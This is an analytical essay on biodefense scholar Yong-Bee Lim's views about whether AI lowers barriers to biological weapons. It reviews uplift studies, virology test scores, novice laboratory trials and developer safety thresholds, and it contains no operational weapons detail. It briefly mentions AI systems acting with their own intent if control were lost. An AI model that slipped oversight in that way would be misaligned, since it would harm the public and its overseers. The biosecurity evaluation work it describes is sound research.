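# Yong-Bee Lim on whether AI lowers the barriers to biological weapons

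## Who Yong-Bee Lim is and what the dispute is about

Biological weapons require expertise as well as materials. Someone has to obtain a pathogen, grow it, produce enough of it and turn it into a weapon, and few people can do all of that. Yong-Bee Lim is a scholar of biodefense, the field of preventing and responding to biological attacks. In recent work, Lim examines whether artificial intelligence (AI) gives more people this expertise, and how policymakers can tell a real change in risk from hype.

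Most attempts at biological attack by non-state groups have failed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, attributes this to the complexity of acquiring, growing, scaling up and weaponizing pathogens. Chaudhry warns that AI combined with automated laboratories could remove this obstacle. Both points appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the report of a June 2025 expert roundtable. The biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that threat assessments often overestimate what AI can do here and underestimate the importance of hands-on skill, according to a summary in the Pandora Report (2026). Lim's position lies between these two.

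Lim came to the subject through security studies. According to their profile at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, they earned a bachelor's degree in psychology, then a master's and a doctorate in biodefense, all at George Mason University. They held research posts at the US Department of Health and Human Services, the National Defense University and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. At the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute in Washington, Lim was deputy director of the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons and the Converging Risks Lab. They also managed the Council's biosecurity projects, according to their Milken Institute speaker profile.

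On March 7, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) announced Lim's appointment as associate director of its Global Risk team. The acknowledgements in the organization's *Converging Risks* (2026), published in May, still gave Lim that title. By June 22, its website listed Lim as a former associate director and a visiting scholar at Arizona State University's College of Global Futures, and the entry was unchanged as of November 9, 2026.

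### Lim's research on do-it-yourself biology

Lim had already studied an older version of this worry, about do-it-yourself (DIY) biology, a movement of hobbyists, artists and citizen scientists who experiment with biology outside universities, companies and government. The movement emerged in 2008 and soon attracted the attention of people who work on biological risk. In 2012, during a public controversy over influenza research, fears grew that DIY biologists would use the published papers to make their own version of the virus, as Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* recounts.

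In their doctoral dissertation, *For Liberty and Accessible Science for All* (2021), Lim broke this worry down into three assumptions: that DIY biologists are likely to have malevolent intent because their ideology is disruptive, that they can complete complex scientific projects because they now have the technology and protocols, and that they herald a world in which anyone, anywhere can obtain life sciences equipment and information. Lim objected that the existing literature offered "little to no evidence" for any of them. George Mason University lists Gregory Koblentz as the dissertation's chair, and Lim later cited him on how experts divide over the likelihood of biological weapons.

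The assumption about complex projects, that a person who has the equipment and the instructions can do the experiment, bears most directly on AI. It has the same weakness whether the instructions come from a published protocol or a chatbot, since neither guarantees that a beginner can carry out the work.

Lim studied nine community labs across the United States in 2019 and 2020 to examine the assumptions. Community labs are shared laboratories open to people who live nearby. Lim observed seven of the labs in person, because the pandemic prevented visits to all nine, and interviewed 43 members over Skype. The research covered why people founded and joined the labs, how the labs organized and funded themselves, and how far they had actually democratized the life sciences. Lim then used this material in a threat assessment that also drew on research about bioterrorism and on the social study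 of science and technology.

In the abstract, Lim mentions "discrepancies" in the biorisk narrative and the labs' "capabilities and limitations", but does not specify how much lab members could do at the bench. The clearest result is therefore that experts had credited amateurs with abilities that nobody had properly documented. This does not show that amateurs lack those abilities, so the dissertation does not prove that skill barriers are high.

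Others have said so more directly. In a 2015 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an undergraduate called the idea of a rogue biohacker making bioweapons very unlikely. The student had spent 13 months at the Joint BioEnergy Institute, a well-equipped Department of Energy laboratory, and had found that advanced experiments were difficult to design and carry out, especially for novices. Scientific American likewise said that making a deadly virus takes expertise far beyond that of a typical community lab. *DIY Biology a Risk in the Making*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is less reassuring and describes the movement as an "emerging and under-governed frontier". One student's experience is limited evidence, but much of the early alarm was not based on observing anyone try to do the work.

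Two features of Lim's study limit what it can show about AI and biological weapons. Lim gathered the data before chatbots with broad scientific knowledge were in general use, so the study provides a baseline for amateurs without that help but doesn't measure what AI adds. The labs were also open, sociable places that let a biosecurity researcher in, and someone planning an attack might well avoid them.

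### The basic terms

The debate involves two kinds of AI. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind a chatbot, is a general AI model trained mainly on text and code. It can explain a scientific paper, outline a plan or suggest why an experiment went wrong. A biological design tool is trained on biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological systems. The best-known example is AlphaFold, from the company DeepMind, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. An LLM responds to questions in ordinary language, whereas many design tools are made for users who already know what to ask for and what to do with the result.

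Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and by working with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Scudellari, in *Biology Hacklabs*, describes a harmless case. Patrik D'haeseleer, a bioinformatician at Lawrence Livermore, could map the genomes of soil bacteria on a computer, but until about a year before the article he was a novice at plating bacteria, or spreading them on a dish to grow. He had plenty of information about bacteria but lacked hands-on practice and an experienced worker's ability to see when a plate looks wrong. The example is also evidence against treating tacit knowledge as a permanent barrier, because D'haeseleer did not stay a novice.

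Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. It is a difference between two groups:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Suppose that 20 of 100 beginners complete a harmless laboratory exercise using the internet, and 30 of another 100 complete it using the internet and an LLM. The uplift is 10 percentage points. The same result could be described as a 50% increase in the success rate, which sounds more alarming. The uplift also depends on what the first group has to work with. If that group also had a better textbook, the uplift would shrink even though the LLM was the same.

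How an experiment defines success matters just as much. It can score people on a written plan, on their answers to technical questions or on physical work in a laboratory, and gains on the written measures may not carry over to laboratory work. According to the roundtable report, several participants at the June 2025 meeting said that clean, general estimates of uplift are hard to produce, especially where success depends on equipment, materials and tacit knowledge as well as information.

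The remaining two terms describe ways AI could increase the risk. AI lowers barriers if it lets more people, including less skilled ones, do what once required experts. It raises the ceiling if it lets already skilled people or states cause more harm than they could before. Participants at the meeting tended to associate LLMs with lower barriers and biological design tools with a higher ceiling.

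That pairing is useful but imprecise. Trained biologists can use LLMs too, and *We're Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI*, an article in AI Frontiers, criticizes most studies for looking at novices when experts with AI could be far more dangerous. The roundtable report's discussion of design tools also includes help with troubleshooting, which less experienced users would value as well. A study that finds no uplift among beginners is therefore evidence about barriers, but provides almost no evidence about the ceiling.

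Expertise is also only one part of risk. In *Converging Risks* the Federation of American Scientists uses a formula familiar from national security work:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm, what they intend and what they are able to do. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let a threat through, and consequence covers the damage that follows. Lower barriers increase the threat by making more people capable of harm. A higher ceiling can also increase the consequence. Because the factors multiply, extra capability adds little to the risk when the people who gain it don't want to do harm. This is one reason Lim's dissertation dealt with the motives of community lab members as well as their projects.

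### The texts and who wrote them

Four texts from Lim's time at the Federation of American Scientists record Lim's views on AI and biology, but how much of each text is Lim's own varies a good deal.

Only the roundtable paper, "Looking to the Future at the Bio x AI Risk Nexus", carries Lim's name alone. It is about three pages long. Lim wrote it as advance reading for the meeting of June 12, 2025, and the Federation published it in January 2026, so its account of AI's abilities was at least seven months old when it appeared. Lim writes "we" in places, but there is no co-author. The paper is the safest source for Lim's own views, including the argument that intent matters as much as capability.

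The paper is in the roundtable report, along with one by Chaudhry on how to conceptualize the risks and one by Oliver Stephenson, the Federation's associate director for AI and emerging technology policy, on how to reduce them. The main part of the report summarizes what participants said. More than 50 experts from universities, industry and government attended the roundtable, including representatives of two congressional offices and officials of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The Federation thanks Lim, Stephenson and two colleagues for contributing to the event and the report, but does not say who wrote the summary.

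The summary's statement that LLMs may be lowering barriers is a view that several participants expressed and others qualified, so it would be wrong to quote it as Lim's. The summary is also not a survey of the field, since the hosts chose the participants, and the Future of Life Institute co-hosted and funded the meeting. The policy options come from the Federation, which states that including them does not imply endorsement by any participant.

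In May 2026 Lim, Stephenson and Andrew Reddie, the founder of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, co-authored a short booklet for policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). It barely covers biology, apart from mentioning the possible spread of biological weapons alongside chemical, nuclear and radiological ones. They write that the diffusion of AI "lowers barriers to entry", but they mean AI in general, and their endnote cites a report on AI in the military. The booklet is therefore weak evidence of Lim's view on biological expertise.

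*Converging Risks*, the longer companion to the booklet, appeared the same month. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) presented it on May 20 as the main result of an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute that also covered cyber, nuclear and military risks. Lim led the project, with Reddie as senior advisor, and more than 300 people took part in its workshops. One sentence in the executive summary comes close to this report's question: AI that is useful for studying biological data "may also lower barriers to harmful experimentation". It is reasonable to assume that Lim, as project leader, would endorse that statement, though a team wrote it.

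## The opposing views and Lim's position between them

The two sides disagree about how hard it is to make a biological weapon once a person has the right information. Some researchers think a motivated beginner with a good AI model can work out the remaining steps. Others think those steps are most of the work, and point to well-funded programs that failed at them.

### The case that barriers are falling

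In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the most direct attack on the idea that the need for laboratory skill protects us. They argue that safety assessments of foundation models (large general models, including LLMs) wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They add that the assessments rely on inadequate tests, and that these flaws may create a false sense of security.

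Brent and McKelvey's argument begins with what tacit knowledge is. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 about the local understanding that buyers and sellers act on but often can't state. Michael Polanyi later applied a similar idea to science, where researchers absorb know-how from traditions and practice. Brent and McKelvey define such know-how as tacit because it is hard to put into words, so any part that someone manages to explain is no longer tacit. A baker may say only that the dough "feels right", but a teacher can often turn that into signs to look for. Brent and McKelvey similarly break laboratory know-how into separate capabilities and propose that a model could give guidance on each.

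Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who killed 77 people in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training, but built a bomb using information from the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post about the RAND paper, his notes show that he did more than follow instructions. He repeatedly had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey judge that this work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. From their own exchanges with leading models of late 2024, they conclude that AI could already give meaningful help and would increase the number of people able to do complicated biological tasks.

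Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can gain practical skill without a teacher. It shows less about AI, because he succeeded with the internet alone, which puts him in the comparison group for measuring how much AI helps. His case was also chosen because he succeeded, and people who try such things and give up rarely leave a record. He worked with chemicals, which behave more predictably than living organisms.

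The argument from definition also has a gap, because putting a skill into words does not by itself pass it on. Experiments are needed to show whether a model's explanations produce skill, and how quickly. The blog post also raises the question of whether AI lowers the barrier or just makes the written parts of the work "look deceptively easy". Still, the models that Brent and McKelvey used are now two years old, and newer ones are much more capable.

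### The case that barriers hold

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the opposing case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that a weapons program depends on expertise more than on materials, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably. Expertise depends on organization, because staff have to work together for years, learn from one another's failures and pass on what they know. Secrecy makes this harder by dividing staff into compartments and limiting who may talk to whom.

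This argument relies heavily on the historical record. The Soviet Union needed a vast program and decades of work to build biological weapons. Iraq had state funding and imported equipment, but its weapons remained crude. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, but its earlier attempts at biological attack caused no known deaths.

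Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also points to repeated predictions of "de-skilling", in which new technology turns expert work into a routine that almost anyone can follow. These predictions date from genetic engineering in the 1980s and returned with later advances in biotechnology. The tools improved, but people still needed skill to make them work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes a related point about LLMs, that access to information is only one part of the chain that leads to harm.

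This history is a limited guide. The number of known programs is small, and none of them had an LLM. Some of their troubles came from managing large secret organizations, which a person working alone with an AI model would partly avoid. Past false alarms are a reason to doubt the next one, but they can't show that it is false. Some de-skilling has also happened, since researchers can now buy made-to-order DNA that once took skilled work at the bench to produce. In the roundtable report from the Federation of American Scientists, Oliver Stephenson notes that its price fell from around $10 per base pair (one "letter" of the genetic code) in 2000 to less than 10 cents, though the decline has largely leveled off.

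Chaudhry's paper in the same report mentions two attacks that hurt people, a cult's poisoning of Oregon residents in 1984 and the anthrax letters of 2001. On balance, they support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. The poisoning was crude and killed nobody. The letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory. No amateur has caused mass casualties with a biological weapon. Brent and McKelvey's strongest answer is that this could still happen, and that no earlier amateur had an expert to consult each time a step failed.

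### Lim's roundtable paper

Brent and McKelvey posted the first version of their paper on June 12, 2025, the day of the roundtable. Lim had already finished writing the roundtable paper, so it was not a reply to theirs. Its subject is also broader. Lim argues that the pace of technology drives the risk, but that expert debate and how governments and societies frame the issue also influence it.

Lim starts with advances in AI, citing the accuracy of AlphaFold and LLM scores on a virology test that match or exceed those of PhD-level scientists. In biology, they cite cloud laboratories, where scientists can run some experiments remotely, and biofoundries, which test biological designs on a large scale. Lim treats it as an axiom that both technologies are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for good or harm, and writes that together they have "vast potential to exacerbate current biological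 weapons risks". Lim takes the worry seriously, but this claim is about potential, and Lim does not estimate how much capability anyone has gained so far.

Lim writes that experts disagree about which risks are most likely and which should come first. In biosecurity, Lim describes some experts who think biological weapons are inevitable, some who see significant barriers to developing them, and some who combine the two views. Lim cites a 2011 article by Koblentz for this split, so the disagreement is more than a decade older than today's chatbots. Lim says it has contributed to differing views on the value of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, on the impact of AI, and on what to do about knowledge that could help an attacker. The word "biosecurity" itself used to mean keeping biological materials, equipment and knowledge in authorized hands, but some now extend it into public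 health.

Lim never says outright which camp they belong to. Placing them in the hybrid group is a fairly safe inference, since Lim takes the technology seriously and also warns against hype.

Lim next discusses public narratives. For AI, Lim borrows four from a 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology: an arms race between countries, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. For biology, Lim lists three of their own: a source of existential risk (especially since COVID-19), a greener way to manufacture things, and an engine of economic growth. Lim says the pandemic has left biology feeling polarized, which makes it harder to agree on a response to rising risks. This is the least developed step in the argument, because Lim does not trace how any of these narratives changed a decision about biological weapons. It is easy to see how one might, though.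 An official who thinks mainly about an arms race will be reluctant to slow AI down, and one who thinks mainly about laboratory accidents may want to restrict biology instead.

### Hype and steady work

Lim briefly argues that technological hype is significantly related to "feast-and-famine cycles". When a new technology appears, experts make speculative predictions about whether it will favor attackers or defenders. Lim concludes that attention to probable new risks has to be balanced with sustained effort in areas such as biosurveillance (watching for signs of outbreaks) and AI safety assessments.

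Lim leaves most of the reasoning unstated, but it is not hard to infer. A frightening prediction attracts money and attention. If the disaster doesn't happen when predicted, both go elsewhere, and programs lose trained staff and useful data. This badly harms disease surveillance, because nobody can recognize an unusual pattern of disease without years of records of the usual one. AI assessments also need continuity, because a single test reveals little about how fast models are improving. Both kinds of work are useful whichever experts turn out to be right. Surveillance catches natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and regular assessment would show whether barriers are falling or holding.

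That last point is the best argument for Lim's conclusion. A government that funds steady work doesn't have to judge every prediction correctly, as it would if it reacted to each one.

Lim offers no budget history to show that biosecurity funding follows hype, so the cycle is plausible but undocumented in the paper. Steady work can also be done poorly. The roundtable report describes BioWatch, a US government program to detect biological agents released in cities, whose false alarms, often set off by naturally occurring microbes, undermined trust in the system. And if a prediction is right and urgent, a steady pace would be too slow. Lim's word "balance" leaves room for a faster response, but they don't say what evidence should trigger it.

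### Intent and capability

Lim writes in the paper that "intent is as key as capability in future discussions." Lim calls biology and AI "value-neutral tools" whose outcomes depend on what people mean to do with them. Lim says that technological barriers to misuse are shifting, depending on where people live and what they have access to, but that people misuse a capability only if they intend harm. Lim therefore wants analysts to follow military doctrine, strategy, norms and social change as well as technical progress. The one exception Lim allows is that AI systems might themselves act with something like intent if people lost control of them.

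In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists turns the same idea into a rule of thumb:

threat = intent × capability

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack and that 1 in 1,000 of them can.

| Invented case | People with intent | Share who are capable | Expected number with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
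| Capability doubles | 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Capability doubles, then intent halves | 500 | 2 in 1,000 | 1 |

Halving intent exactly cancels the doubling of capability, which is the sense in which intent is "as key".

The symmetry is less comforting when the changes are larger. If AI made people ten times as capable, the number who intend harm would have to fall by 90%, from 1,000 to 100, to offset it. New software can spread within months, but it is hard to think of any policy that has, even slowly, reduced the number of would-be mass killers by that much.

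A deeper problem is that the two factors affect each other. Some people may never seriously consider an attack because it seems impossible, and an easier route could change their minds. If doubling capability also drew in another 200 people, the threat in the invented example would be 2.4 instead of 2. Intent also produces capability, since the people who most want to do something, such as Breivik, are the ones who will spend years learning how. Persuading the 500 least committed people to give up might therefore leave the one capable person in the group, and the threat would not fall. Lim's team similarly warns in the same report that the factors in the wider risk formula are not always independent and that the formula is a heuristic, not a literal equation.

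Intent is also hard to detect, because people who want to use an AI model for an attack keep it secret, whereas evaluators can test what the model can do. A government that waited for evidence of intent could easily wait too long, particularly with a person acting alone. This is a good practical reason to work on capability even if intent matters just as much.

The best reply is that governments can influence intent without measuring it in each person. In *Converging Risks*, Lim's team suggests that some attacks become less attractive if attackers expect a society to recover quickly and identify who was responsible, though they admit that this effect is less direct than the other benefits of preparedness. Most items on Lim's own list of things to watch, including doctrine and norms, also leave public traces. Chaudhry adds that states still see limited military use in large-scale biological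 weapons because they are hard to control, which suggests that such calculations already hold some states back.

This reply works well for states and for groups with political goals, because they have something to lose, but poorly for someone who wants destruction for its own sake and does not expect to survive. Lim's claim is therefore most useful for correcting analysts who treat a model's test score as a measure of danger, and less useful as a guide to stopping the lone attacker whom Brent and McKelvey have in mind.

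### How the later reports develop the argument

Participants at the roundtable said that AI may lower barriers and raise the ceiling at the same time, a point missing from Lim's paper. Several noted that existing risk frameworks tend to assume that only a few well-resourced actors have dangerous biological capabilities. If both changes are happening, a policy designed for only one group, whether a few governments or the new amateurs, will miss the other.

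In its summary of the discussion, the Federation of American Scientists also advises policymakers not to assume that impressive AI outputs translate into real-world capability or that today's bottlenecks will last. Brent and McKelvey risk making the first assumption when they infer what a model's users could do from the guidance it gives. Anyone who relies on the history of failed programs risks making the second. The advice closely fits Lim's position, but it does not come from Lim's own paper.

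*Converging Risks* discusses biology in only a few passages. Lim's team writes that AI lowers informational barriers while experimental constraints "remain significant". In discussing worst cases, they list the remaining barriers as laboratory work, tacit knowledge and obtaining materials. They expect AI to expand existing threats more than to transform them immediately. Their worst case involves new pathogens and also attackers who might move faster than officials can detect an outbreak, trace its source and respond. They urge governments to deploy defensive tools before widely available AI "substantially" lowers barriers to harmful biological work, which implies that in May 2026 they thought this had not yet happened.

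*Converging Risks* is more careful about test scores than Lim's roundtable paper from a year earlier, which offered the virology results as a sign of expertise. The team cautions that a high score on virology questions does not necessarily mean a model can help someone do harmful work. They recommend evaluations that consider access, intent and capability together and focus on the real bottlenecks, and they cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book as an example of how to analyze those bottlenecks. Ouagrham-Gormley is the leading skeptic, and the project Lim led uses the book to decide what to measure without adopting its conclusion that the barriers will hold.

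The report also sorts opinion about AI in general into three views. In the "mirage" view, AI is a limited technology that people have oversold, and one danger is that officials neglect ordinary problems while worrying about imaginary ones. In the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but comparable to electricity or steam, and it changes the world gradually as people and institutions adopt it. Its risks include the spread of capabilities to less sophisticated actors, in biosecurity and other fields. In the "autonomous power" view, AI systems may become actors with goals of their own. The Federation of American Scientists says it relies mostly on the normal technology and autonomous power views because they show global risks most clearly, and keeps the mirage view as a caution against hype.

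Lim's roundtable paper draws on all three views. Its warning about hype fits the view that AI is a mirage, its description of tools as value-neutral fits the view that AI is a normal technology, and its exception for loss of control fits the view that AI is an autonomous power. That exception matters for the formula because, if an AI system could form harmful goals itself, reducing the number of people who want an attack would no longer be enough.

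The three views are about how far AI will go, so they don't settle the argument about laboratory skill. A person can expect very capable AI and still believe that growing and handling organisms will remain difficult. Brent and McKelvey's argument and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's both fit within the normal technology view, since both are about what people can do with a tool.

Two of the questions that Lim's team wants policymakers to ask of any proposal are more helpful here: what evidence would support or challenge the risk, and will it arrive in time? The most useful evidence on the dispute over barriers would come from watching people attempt practical laboratory work with and without AI. Timing is a problem. One roundtable participant pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 came out in 2024 and tested models created in 2022.

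## What studies show about language models and laboratory skill

In the roundtable paper, Lim cites a single set of test scores to support the claim that LLMs have gained biological expertise. Lim's colleagues also draw on two experiments from early 2024 in which people planned biological attacks on paper. None of this work involved anyone working in a laboratory, but researchers have since run a large trial that did.

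### The virology test that Lim cites

The scores come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Lim cites as a sign that LLMs have "aspects of expertise". Lim's source is *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the test with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, so he has a stake in the test.

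The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop the questions, often from difficulties in their own experiments, and tried to make them hard to answer with a web search. The researchers also tested experts on questions from their own subfields, excluding any the experts had written or reviewed. *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter summary, reports that the experts averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Hendrycks and Hiscott put o3 at the 95th percentile of the experts.

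The low expert average partly reflects the marking. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that participants had to identify every true statement in a list of 4 to 10, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong.

The VCT compares a model with experts, so it can't measure uplift, which would require comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Hendrycks and Hiscott nevertheless argue that the risk grows by orders of magnitude if skills once limited to a few hundred leading virologists become available to hundreds of millions of people. Their argument assumes that a chatbot user gains a virologist's skills. But a correct answer about a failed experiment helps only someone who has got far enough to have the problem and can describe it.

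A developer's report from November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report*, describes the VCT more cautiously, as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists is similarly cautious about virology scores and calls for "construct-valid" benchmarks, meaning tests that measure what they are supposed to measure.

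### The planning studies of 2024

The Federation of American Scientists says in its summary of the roundtable that easier access to knowledge does not automatically lead to real-world harm, and cites a RAND study. The study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), was a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of an attacker. Its 36 participants ranged from experts to novices. Some planned with only the internet, and others also had one of two LLMs. Experts judged how viable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly better.

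The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect, and none of them tried to carry out a plan. They also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

Chaudhry and Stephenson both also cite an OpenAI trial, which Patwardhan and colleagues described in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024). The trial gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students either internet access alone or internet access plus GPT-4, and graders scored their written answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Chaudhry describes this as at most a "mild uplift". Like the RAND exercise, the trial couldn't show whether anyone could do the laboratory work. The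 experts' larger gain is weak evidence that people who already know biology get more out of an LLM, which would matter more for raising the ceiling than for lowering barriers.

Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. Stephenson sets them beside Anthropic's more recent decision, in May 2025, to introduce stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, with its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic calls this a precaution, because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific background who tried to develop such weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to the decision, but they also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. The safeguards are therefore evidence of the company's growing concern, but they don't measure how much the model helps.

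### Beginners at the computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using LLMs and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

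The headline result, that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 12 percentage points. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them, higher than the experts' 22.2%. The experts worked without LLMs and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favors the novices.

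Novices using LLMs often did worse than the models alone. On one molecular biology test they averaged 25.3%, against 49.2% for the best model by itself. The novices evidently didn't use all the help the models could give, perhaps because they couldn't tell when to trust a model.

LLMs made no significant difference on one task, a long virology problem for which researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants without LLMs scored 58.2%, and those with them scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, much of the help an LLM gives a beginner is in finding the right material.

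Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs may be materially lowering a historic barrier to biological weapons, which they define as specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge. Their data support this conclusion for expertise, at least in written and computer-based work, but cannot support it for tacit knowledge because nobody in the study handled physical materials. They say it is an urgent open question whether the results carry over to physical laboratories.

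### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on that question is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial began on June 26, 2025, two weeks after the roundtable. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks, including growing cells and assembling DNA, that together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training and goals, but no instructions for the experiments.

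The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The uplift, by the formula introduced earlier, was minus 1.4 percentage points, but the gap amounts to one person, so we can conclude very little from it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is weak evidence that LLMs do nothing, but it counts against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months.

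Other results lean toward the LLM group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant. The LLM group also completed this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and a larger share of the LLM group reached 21 of them.

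Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the likelihood of success to more than a doubling. They ran this analysis only after the low completion rates were clear, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than as a finding in its own right.

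The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks, while someone with a strong motive could keep going for years.

### Why the results differ

LLMs probably helped so much in one study and so little in the other because the tasks differed. A difference between generations of AI can't explain the results, since the two groups of researchers used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

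| What novices did | Study | Success or score without LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered VCT questions | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Solved a long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | Zhang and colleagues | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Grew cells in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% |

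The expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and put them into technical language. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not know what to ask and may not recognize a wrong answer. Participants in the trial who used LLMs more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Planning falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. It requires people to combine many answers, but a plan can contain a mistake that appears only when someone carries it out. In the laboratory, beginners also have to judge by sight and touch. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, which suggests that they learned a good deal by watching someone else do the work.

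A large gain in knowledge can also look small in a project's final results. Suppose, for illustration, that a beginner has a 20% chance of making a sound plan and then a 10% chance of carrying it out, so 2% of beginners succeed. If an LLM raises the first figure to 80% and doesn't change the second, 8% succeed. The success rate has quadrupled, but 92% still fail, and a trial with 75 people in each group would produce, on average, only six successes with the LLM and one or two without it. Whether the fourfold increase or the 92% failure rate matters more depends on how many people try, which is why Lim's emphasis on intent is relevant.

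### How developers rate the newest models

AI companies now make stronger statements than they did in 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 document on its Mythos 5.1 model uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1, which is mainly about barriers, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2, which is mainly about the ceiling, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2. In May 2025 it had said only that it couldn't rule out the kind of help CB-1 describes.

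Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence from the system card, the safety report published with the model. Teams used the model on demanding research scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

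These results concern the ceiling more than barriers. They show a gap much like the one in the novice studies, in that the model saves a lot of time on work that still wouldn't succeed. The time savings are estimates. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have changed it.

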